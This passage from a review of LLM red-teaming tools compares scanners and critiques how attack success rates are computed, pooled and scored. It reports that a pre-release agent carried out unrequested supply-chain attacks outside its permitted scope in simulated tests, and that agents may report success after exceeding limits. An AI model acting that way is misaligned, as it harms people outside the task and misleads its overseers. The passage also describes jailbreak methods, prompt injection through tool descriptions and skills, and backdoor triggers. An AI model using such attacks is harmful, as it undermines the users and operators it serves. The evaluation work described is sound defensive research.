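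When the job ends, the service writes the results and an HTML report to the user's storage. It can also log them in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, where the user can compare runs. Each job normally generates new requests, so a small change between two runs may come from the requests rather than the model.

### An agent that picks the attacks

Red Hat's users choose the models, but the default job sets the sequence of attacks. Dreadnode's paper *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a system in which an agent chooses the attacks. The tester types a goal in ordinary language, such as testing whether a model will write malware. The agent selects from more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms (ways of rewriting a prompt, such as encoding or translating it) and 130 scorers. It writes and runs a Python script that combines them, then uploads the results to Dreadnode's platform.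 The tester can then request a change, such as a multi-turn attack if single messages failed, without describing the target again.

The researchers tried this on Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a related method called GAP, with four transforms or none. It ran 674 attacks over 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The main result was an attack success rate of 85%.

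The detailed counts don't support the 85% figure as most readers would understand it. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in a refusal. Adding the partial ones to the full jailbreaks gives 62.5%. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" that the platform recorded. Only 421 attacks ended in anything other than a refusal, so if each finding comes from a different attack, at least 152 findings come from refusals. The platform graded exactly 152 findings as low severity, meaning they scored between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. The 85% therefore seems to include 152 attacks that the platform classed as refused.

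The rates for each attack are 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP. No average of those three can be 85%, so they use yet another unit, in which a goal probably counts as broken if any version of the attack succeeded. The agent also didn't run all 1,020 combinations of the 68 goals, three attacks and five transform settings, so the published rates for two transforms may come from different mixes of goals and attacks.

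Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. An attacker that keeps rewriting a prompt until the judge marks the attack as successful will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's, and using the same model for both roles may make this easier. The platform lets a person overrule any verdict and then recalculates the totals, but the case study reports no error rate from such a review.

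Dreadnode says the system cuts the work from weeks to hours. Three hours is fast, but no team did the same assessment by hand for comparison, and the researchers expect a comprehensive assessment to take days. They also haven't tested whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would.

This convenience makes tests harder to repeat, because the same sentence typed twice may lead the agent to different attacks. The script defines the test, and the researchers stress that a tester can inspect it and run it again. Rerunning it keeps the same attacks, transforms and scorers, but the attacker LLM will still write new prompts each time. To check whether a new version of a model is safer, a tester should keep the first session's script, run it several times on both versions, and also replay the stored prompts that succeeded. A new conversation with the agent is better suited to looking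 for new weaknesses.

### Testing the layers around the model

The three systems so far mostly send prompts to a model. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent point out that an agent can have faults that no prompt would reveal. Their open-source framework, AI-Infra-Guard, divides an agent system into four layers and uses a different kind of test on each.

| Layer | What the test looks for | How it decides |
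|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Exposed or outdated software that runs the model | Fixed rules |
| Tools | Faults or hidden instructions in the tools an agent can call | An LLM reads code and descriptions |
| Agent behaviour | Leaked secrets, misuse of tools, obedience to planted instructions, access to other users' data | An LLM converses with the agent, with planted markers where possible |
| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | Jailbreaks at scale and an LLM judge |

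The infrastructure scan identifies the software on a server and looks up its known faults. It has 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 AI products. A common fault is a model server with no password, which lets strangers use an expensive machine. Some rules confirm a problem, for example by fetching a configuration file that should be private. Others infer it from the software's version, and 87 report a problem whenever the product is present. If the scanner can't read the version, it ignores the version condition. Its reports therefore mix proven and possible faults, which the developers separate by confidence.

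The tool layer covers servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications find and call outside tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads and trusts. The LLM auditor examines the source code if available; otherwise, it calls the tools and studies their replies. Yang and colleagues found that LLM auditors tend to report too much, so their written rules cover at length what not to report.

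The same method audits skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent, and this is the part of the framework with published detection accuracy. On a benchmark that Tencent's team built, the auditor caught between 95% and almost 100% of the bad skills with each of nine underlying models. It wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 18.7% of the harmless ones, depending on the model, although all nine received the same instructions. A pipeline should therefore record which model judged the results at every layer, not just in the jailbreak tests.

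Four LLM-driven testers check agent behaviour by talking to the finished application. One of them asks the agent to fetch a page that contains a secret marker, and counts the attack as successful only if the marker appears in the reply, so a string search replaces a judgment. To limit costs, a tester begins with mild requests, moves to stronger ones only after a refusal, and stops looking for a type of fault once it has found an example.

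The model layer resembles the jailbreak grids described earlier. It has 16 datasets with 7,248 harmful prompts, about 70 kinds of encoding and several multi-turn attacks. Two of the datasets supply 74% of the prompts, so a pooled ASR would mostly reflect those two.

The layers' results shouldn't be averaged together, because the model test gives a success rate, while the behaviour test stops at the first success and so can show only that a fault exists. AI-Infra-Guard reports both in a common format, with a type, a severity, the evidence and a suggested fix. It doesn't yet use one layer's findings to direct another layer's tests, which Yang and colleagues list as future work. For example, knowing what software a server runs could help the behaviour testers decide what to try.

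### The steps that turn several reports into one

A pipeline needs six steps to get from several tools to one set of results. None of the four systems does all of them.

| Step | BlackIce | Red Hat | Dreadnode's agent | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common target interface | Partly, through patches | Yes | Yes | Yes within the behaviour layer |
| Shared list of attack classes | For the collection, not for each test | Yes | Yes | Within layers |
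| One result format | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of duplicate prompts | No | Counts each request once | No | No |
| Re-scoring by one evaluator | No | One judge from the start | One judge model in the case study | No |
| Report by class | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The common interface should connect every tool to the same version of the model, with the same system prompt, filters, temperature and maximum answer length. Red Hat's job keeps most of these the same by sending all requests to one endpoint. AI-Infra-Guard has an adapter that lets the same behaviour tests run on agents from different platforms. In BlackIce, the tester has to set up each tool separately and check that the settings match.

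MITRE ATLAS is an obvious choice for the shared list because several tools already use its codes, but the codes need checking. BlackIce lists supply chain attacks under AML.T0010, while Dreadnode's researchers give the code as AML.T0049. A program that merged the two by code would put the same kind of attack in two classes. ATLAS also classifies attacks by technique, not harm, so a role-play that produces a phishing email and one that produces bomb instructions are both AML.T0054. Each test therefore needs a second label for the harm, as in garak's table of techniques against intents, and someone has to label the tests one by one.

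A converter puts the results in one format, giving each attempt a record with the tool and its version, the target's settings, the goal, the full prompt or conversation, the answer, the original verdict, and any error. It must also define what counts as one attempt. Dreadnode's 674 attacks took 7,727 trials, an average of 11.5 each. If every jailbroken attack had exactly one successful trial, the same run would have a success rate of 59.5% per attack and 5.2% per trial. Results from a tool that logs conversations and a tool that logs messages will therefore look very different until the converter counts attempts the same way for both. The converter must also reconcile the scores, because 1.0 means harmful compliance in Red Hat's report and may mean a pass in another tool's.

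Duplicates are likely because scanners take prompts from the same public collections. AI-Infra-Guard's model layer extends DeepTeam, another open-source tool, and includes AdvBench, which many jailbreak studies also use. Suppose two tools send 100 prompts each, and 60 of them are old jailbreaks that both tools share and the target always blocks. The other 40 prompts are different in each tool, and half of them succeed. Each tool's success rate is 20%, and simply merging the results also gives 20%. With the duplicates removed, there are 140 prompts and 40 successes, or 29%. The tester can keep both answers to a shared prompt but should count the prompt only once. Attacks written during the test rarely match word for word, so the tester has to group them by goal.

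### When one tool reports 55% and another 9%

The need for re-scoring is clearest in the GPT-4o jailbreak results from the comparison by Brokman and colleagues, where garak reported 55% on 802 prompts and PyRIT reported 9% on 310. A pipeline that averaged the two figures would report 32%, and one that pooled all 1,112 prompts would report 42%.

Averaging makes sense when two measurements estimate the same quantity and differ by chance. Allowing for sampling error, garak's rate is between about 52% and 58% and PyRIT's is between about 6% and 13%. Chance can't explain that gap, and their average, 32%, is far outside both ranges. The average also depends on which tools are in the pipeline. Adding a third tool whose attacks never work would cut it from 32% to 21%, but the model would be no safer because an attacker could still use the prompts that work.

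The tester could measure how much of the gap comes from scoring by sending all 1,112 stored answers, along with each attack's goal, to one evaluator. If that evaluator gave a rate of 40% for garak's prompts and 15% for PyRIT's, the gap would shrink from 46 points to 25. Scoring would then account for 21 points of the original gap and the attacks for the other 25.

Re-scoring can't separate the effect of an attack's technique from the effect of its request. garak's prompts may be better at getting past refusals, or they may ask for things that GPT-4o was more willing to provide. To find out which, the tester would have to run both tools' techniques on one set of goals, as the jailbreak grids do. The tester should also move garak's persona prompts to another class before re-scoring, because an evaluator that looks for harm will count nearly all of them as failed.

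A single evaluator makes the scoring consistent but not necessarily correct, so a person should still label a sample of the answers from each tool. Erez and colleagues use a disagreement rate, which helps to decide where to look first when it is calculated between each tool's own verdicts and the common evaluator's. With three or more evaluators, they average the rate over all pairs.

The jailbreak row of the final report should list garak and PyRIT separately. For each tool, it should give the number of distinct prompts, the attack success rate under the common evaluator, how often that evaluator disagreed with the tool's own verdicts, and the number of unscored answers. If both tools attacked the same goals, the row can also give the share of goals on which at least one of them succeeded. A total over all attack classes would bring back the problem with averaging, and garak's aggregate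 score can't serve as that total because it covers only garak's own probes.

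## What these assessments leave untested

A merged report has rows only for the attack classes that at least one tool tested, so readers are unlikely to notice when a class is missing. The easiest way to find these gaps is to compare the report with a list that somebody else compiled. Two suitable lists are the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, to which several of the tools already map their results, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

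### The OWASP list, item by item

OWASP (2024) chose the ten risks in the 2025 edition of its list through brainstorming, votes and feedback from people who secure these applications. The list covers whole applications, so some items have little to do with how a model answers prompts. A prompt-based scan can test two of the ten risks well, five in part and three hardly at all.

Of the risks on OWASP's list, scanners test prompt injection (LLM01) best, because OWASP defines it broadly enough to include jailbreaks and a scanner's main job is to send hostile instructions. Indirect injection is harder to test, because the hostile text has to reach the model by the route the application uses, such as a web search or an uploaded file. A scanner that pastes a poisoned document into its own prompt tests how the model reacts, but not whether the application would have removed the hidden text or marked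 it as untrusted.

A scan of a bare model can't test for system prompt leakage (LLM07), because the model has no system prompt to leak. Leakage is easy to test if the target includes its real system prompt, since the tester can compare each answer with that prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

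For sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), a scan can try to extract training text or secrets that the tester planted. It can't reliably recognise a real secret it wasn't given, because an invented email address and a customer's real one look alike. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction works better when the attacker already knows part of the text. A scan that starts without that knowledge will therefore understate what a well-informed attacker could get.

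Improper output handling (LLM05) arises when an application passes the model's output to another program without checking it. garak's cross-site scripting probes can show that a model will write a dangerous script, but whether a browser runs the script depends on the application's code. If the page displays the model's output as plain text, the script doesn't run.

Excessive agency (LLM06) means that an application has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. A test can catch an agent misusing a tool, but it won't reveal a permission that none of the prompts led the agent to use. Reading the list of permissions is a quicker and more reliable way to find unneeded ones.

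Misinformation (LLM09) can be tested when the evaluator has the correct answers, but the scoring can still fail badly. In garak's false-claims category, the built-in evaluator agreed with the verifier on only 2% of answers. For unbounded consumption (LLM10), which covers exhausted resources and unexpected costs, a tester can provoke very long answers and count the tokens. But the limits on spending and request rates are part of the service around the model, and an attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure them.

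The three items that prompts hardly reach are supply chain risks (LLM03), data and model poisoning (LLM04), and vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08).

Supply chain risks come from other people's models, data and software. garak tests one narrow case, in which the model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. Finding a malicious component usually requires reading the component itself. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, did this for popular agent skills from a public catalogue and found latent vulnerabilities in more than 17% of them. They count a skill as vulnerable if its contents could plausibly make an agent exceed its authority, so the figure isn't a rate of successful attacks, though they did trigger real incidents with a few of the skills. A company's ordinary security scanner may also miss these risks. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard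 databases have few entries for AI software, and that irregular version numbers make it hard for tools to detect outdated versions.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists pre-training, fine-tuning, and the conversion of text into embeddings as stages where this can happen. The hardest result to detect is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the prompt. If the trigger were, for example, a random pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10 billion possible pairs. garak's default Auditor scan has roughly 26,000 different prompts. Even if each contained 100 different random pairs, the scan would try only 2.6 million, or about 0.03%. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning or safety training,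 so a model's developer can't assume that its own training removed one.

Vector and embedding weaknesses concern the stores from which an application retrieves documents. According to OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, one customer's data can leak to another if they share a store. A scanner with a single account can't tell whether a retrieved passage belongs to somebody else. To check for a leak, a tester would need two accounts and a marker planted in one of them. The same page describes embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs the original text from its stored embeddings. This requires access to the embeddings, which a chat interface doesn't provide.

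OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that it keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them and renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure". In SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, only the first two categories keep their numbers. LLM08, for example, changes from retrieval stores in 2025 to hidden context in 2026. A scan report that cites any code from LLM03 to LLM10 without the year is therefore ambiguous.

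### What the attacker controls

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has 13 distinct entries for generative AI, several listed under more than one attacker aim. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker can control, which shows the limits of a scan more clearly than the list of aims does.

| The attacker controls | Attacks this allows | Does a scan by prompts test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection, extraction of prompts and data | Yes |
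| Documents or pages the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Only if the tester can plant the text |
| Part of the training data | Data poisoning, backdoors | No |
| The model's parameters | Model poisoning, removal of refusals by fine-tuning | No |

The last row matters for any model with public weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak. GPT-OSS-120B resisted jailbreaks best on average in the Jailbreak Foundry grid, but anyone can download its weights. That result is useful to a company that runs the model behind its own interface, but it is much weaker evidence of what a determined criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

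### Which tools test which attacks

The next table compares seven of the tools by the attack classes described in their documentation or in a published study. "Unknown" means that the material cited for a tool doesn't show whether it has the feature.

| Attack class | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval | Promptfoo | AI-Infra-Guard | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part (prompt injection) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
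| Multi-turn jailbreaks | One prototype | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive attacks | One prototype | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Insecure code | In part (malicious code) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | In part (code of the agent's tools) | No |
| Data leakage | Yes | Unknown | Yes (2024 version) | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
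| Languages other than English | In part (translation) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Images and audio | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Tool use by agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In part (skill at cyberattacks) | Unknown | Yes | No |

Of the 63 cells, 29 are unknown, including 16 in the last three rows. A buyer who cares about voice assistants or agents should therefore ask the tool's developers.

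A "yes" means only that the tool has some test for that attack class. For instance, garak and AI-Infra-Guard both test indirect prompt injection, but garak puts the hidden instructions in its own prompts, while AI-Infra-Guard can test a running agent that fetches a page. Agent Security Index suggests five questions for comparing tools, including whether the tool can attack a real application as well as a bare model and whether it can run on every release. None covers how accurately a tool scores answers, which the Fujitsu studies found to vary widely.

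Vassilev and colleagues say that translating an attack into a less common language can help it get past safety training, which may have been mostly in English. Srivastava and colleagues say that JailBench, a Chinese collection, uncovered weaknesses that English collections missed.

*JAI-Trust* (大塚, 2026), from a Japanese benchmark project, reports sending the same 80 prompts to GPT-OSS-120B in English and Japanese. The model gave five unsafe answers in English and seven in Japanese, for attack success rates of 6.2% and 8.8%. The slides describe the model as more vulnerable in Japanese, but two extra failures in 80 could easily be chance.

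The project's translation method is more useful than its result. Security experts corrected the machine translations and left variables, code and some other fragments in English so that the attacks would still work. Without that step, automatic translation could break an attack and make the model look safer in the second language.

### Prompts that the developer has already seen

Developers can download the prompts in an open-source scanner and train a model to refuse them, or add a filter that recognises them. The prompts may also enter the training data unintentionally, since developers collect text from public websites.

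Training against known attacks is sensible and makes the model safer against those prompts, but the scan's result then no longer generalises to new ones. Suppose a class has 200 public prompts that once succeeded 20% of the time and now never succeed. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1.5%. But that bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the 200, which excludes new prompts that an attacker writes.

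Vassilev and colleagues describe one way this gap could arise. Some jailbreaks work because the model can understand a form of input that its safety training didn't cover, such as text in an unusual encoding. Training on one encoding may not protect against others. A study that Srivastava and colleagues review found a similar problem in filters, whose performance varied greatly with the style of jailbreak. On unfamiliar data, simple methods could match or beat the most advanced detectors.

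Outsiders can check whether the public prompts are still a useful test by writing private prompts that use the same techniques and goals. If the true attack success rate on new prompts is 10%, a set of 40 will produce at least one success 98.5% of the time. A public rate near zero alongside four or five private successes would be good evidence that the public prompts have stopped being useful. Private prompts also become less useful, because sending them to a commercial model shows them to its provider. Testers therefore need a supply of new prompts, and tools take time to add newly published attacks.

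### Attacks that adapt to the target

Testing with a fixed list of prompts shows only whether those prompts work, but an adaptive attacker can find prompts that aren't on the list. In the comparison of prompt injection attacks described earlier, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded nearly twice as often as the strongest static one on one small model.

Research on agent skills supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Mecca and colleagues review several attacks that hide instructions in a skill. In one of them, SkillJect, an attacker agent rewrites the skill after seeing what the victim agent did. This attack succeeded 34% to 57% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The hand-written attacks in an earlier benchmark, Skill-Inject, succeeded 7% to 17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The models and tasks differ, so adaptation may explain only part of that gap.

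These results don't give a multiplier for converting a static scan's ASR into an adaptive one, because the gain depends on the target, the attacker LLM and above all the budget. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find. An adaptive result should therefore come with the number of queries allowed per goal, and ideally with the ASR at several budgets. If the rate is 10% after 20 queries, 25% after 100 and still rising after 500, the rate at 500 is only a lower limit.

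大塚 proposes to grade an agent by the strength of the attack it withstands. The grade would depend on the attacker's access, knowledge and tools, whether the attack adapts, and how the tester judges success. An agent that an outsider could compromise with a simple attack would get a low score, even if it failed no more often than an agent that only an insider could compromise. The project also plans to build an automated tester that observes the target and changes its plan, with development due in the 2026 financial year. The project has published no results from either proposal.

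### The model and the system around it

Most published assessments test a bare model, but people mostly use models through applications. A tester can't predict an application's attack success rate from the model's, because the application can raise or lower it.

Filters and instructions usually lower the attack success rate, by an amount that is hard to guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 attacks get a harmful answer from the bare model and that a filter misses 10 of the 100. About two attacks get through if the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, ten if the model fails on every attack the filter misses, and none if it fails on none of them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, so the tester shouldn't assume that two is right. Running the attacks on the complete system would show how many get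 through.

An application can also raise the risk by letting the model read email or search a customer database, which gives attackers ways in that a bare model doesn't have. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the LLM receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command.

An attack's success rate also depends on the task. POISE, another of the attacks that Mecca and colleagues review, hides one plausible instruction in a skill. Against the same coding agent, it succeeded 89% of the time on 25 tasks from one benchmark and 16% on 27 tasks from another. A company whose tasks resemble neither set would learn little from either number.

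Some answers that look harmless reveal a weakness in an application. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes research at Akamai, a security company, on more than 170 real AI assistants. An assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still describe its tools, permissions and refusal rules, which would help an attacker plan. A scanner that scores each answer for harm would not count this as a successful attack. Akamai sells a product that detects this kind of probing, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but the explanation is plausible. The 2026 OWASP list covers this weakness under hidden context exposure.

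WithSecure's tests of R1 and o1-preview, which tried each model with and without an application's precautions, are a rare public example of how much the application around a model matters. A team that builds an application can test its own system the same way with little extra work, since scanners such as garak accept a finished application as a target. If the tester scans the model alone first, the difference between the two results shows which vulnerabilities the application adds or removes.

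### Failures without an attacker

Every attack class in the table involves somebody who wants the model to misbehave. NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. OWASP does count accidental prompt injection. In its example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant unaware of it triggers the detection by asking an LLM to improve a résumé.

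Agents can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), UK AISI reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of fully simulated runs. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off in these runs.

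A scanner that sends hostile prompts and scores the replies cannot detect an agent exceeding its limits during a normal task. Testing for this requires a simulated environment, a normal task with clear limits, and a log of the agent's actions. The evaluator then has to check the actions against the limits, because the agent's final message may report success even if the agent exceeded them.

### What fixed prompts are good for

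A fixed list is still useful. It is cheap to run, and Erez and colleagues put the cost of one garak scan at about $15. It also lets a developer compare two versions of a model on the same questions, which makes small changes much easier to detect.

Suppose a developer runs the same 200 attack prompts on the old and new versions of a model, and 10 succeed on the old version and 18 on the new. If these were two separate random samples, the difference of four percentage points would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so it could be chance. Because the prompts are the same, the developer can instead count the ones whose result changed. Suppose nine prompts that used to fail now succeed, and one that used to succeed now fails. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about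 2% of the time. The developer therefore has evidence of a regression and nine specific prompts to investigate.

An adaptive attack can't provide this comparison because it writes different prompts for each version. The fixed list needs the same settings in every run, since changing the batch size alone can change a model's answers. Running the list twice on the old version shows how many results change by chance.

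The method works best if the developer hasn't trained on the list. Testers should also add each confirmed failure from an adaptive or human test to a regression set. They can then use the set to check that old problems stay fixed, and use other tests to look for new ones.

### Why counting probes doesn't measure coverage

Scanner developers, including Fujitsu, often advertise the size of their test collections. A larger collection may contain more kinds of attack or more versions of the same attack.

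The Japanese project shows the difference by sorting the items in four existing benchmarks into the 2025 OWASP categories. The slides list a total of 2,547 items, but the category counts add up to 2,587, which is also the combined size of the four benchmarks.

| OWASP category (2025) | All items | The 80 items used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,256 | 24 |
| Prompt injection | 571 | 32 |
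| Unbounded consumption | 449 | 3 |
| Improper output handling | 114 | 16 |
| Data and model poisoning | 99 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 73 | 5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 22 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 1 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 1 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 1 | 0 |

Three categories hold 88% of the items, and three others have one item each. Ecologists measure this kind of imbalance by squaring each category's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. Ten equal categories would score 10. The full collection scores 3.1, so it is about as varied as three equal categories. The set of 80 items is 1/32 the size but scores slightly higher, at 3.4, although it leaves out half of the list.

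The category labels are also open to question, and counting items by category measures coverage only if the items test what the category describes. Of the 1,256 misinformation items, 1,218 come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A correct answer about a dangerous chemical isn't misinformation in the usual sense, and a model that refused every such question could still invent facts about other subjects.

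Counting the combinations of settings tested would measure coverage better than counting prompts. Suppose a tester wants to cover 20 techniques, 30 kinds of harm, 10 languages, and both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. That makes 12,000 combinations, too many for most budgets. But 600 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as each technique with each harm. Software testers call this pairwise coverage. In contrast, 5,000 English prompts using the same five techniques would cover at most 150 of the 600 pairs of technique and harm. A pairwise set can still miss a weakness that appears only when three particular settings are combined, and one test per combination will miss most weaknesses that appear only occasionally.

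garak's experimental table of techniques against intents shows which combinations a scan tried. ASTRAL, an automated test generator, uses coverage criteria to choose which prompts to write. Srivastava and colleagues report that it exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites.

A tester can also measure what a scan detects by planting known faults. Mecca and colleagues built a program that adds one of nine types of threat to a harmless skill and records exactly what it changed. A scanner gets credit only if it finds that change, because a warning about another part of the skill would be luck. Their own detector found every planted fault in 345 controlled cases, but some of those faults came from the team's own generator, so other people's attacks may be harder to find. On MalSkillBench, another collection of malicious skills, scanners using older, fixed-rule methods caught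 21% to 35% of the prompt injection and agent-control attacks, while the best LLM-based detector caught 98%.

The same approach would work for an application. A team could hide one marker in the system prompt and another in a second customer's records, put an instruction in a document the application reads, and see which of these the scan reports. If the scan found 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. This rate would be more informative than the number of probes, but it would cover only the kinds of fault the team planted.

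The failures a scan finds give a rough idea of how many other kinds remain. Suppose 40 confirmed failures include 12 that are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians use for unseen species, divides 12 by 40 to give a 30% chance that the next failure would be of a new kind, so the tester should keep going. If every kind had appeared several times, more prompts from the same scanner would probably add little, and the remaining budget would be better spent on a different method of attack.
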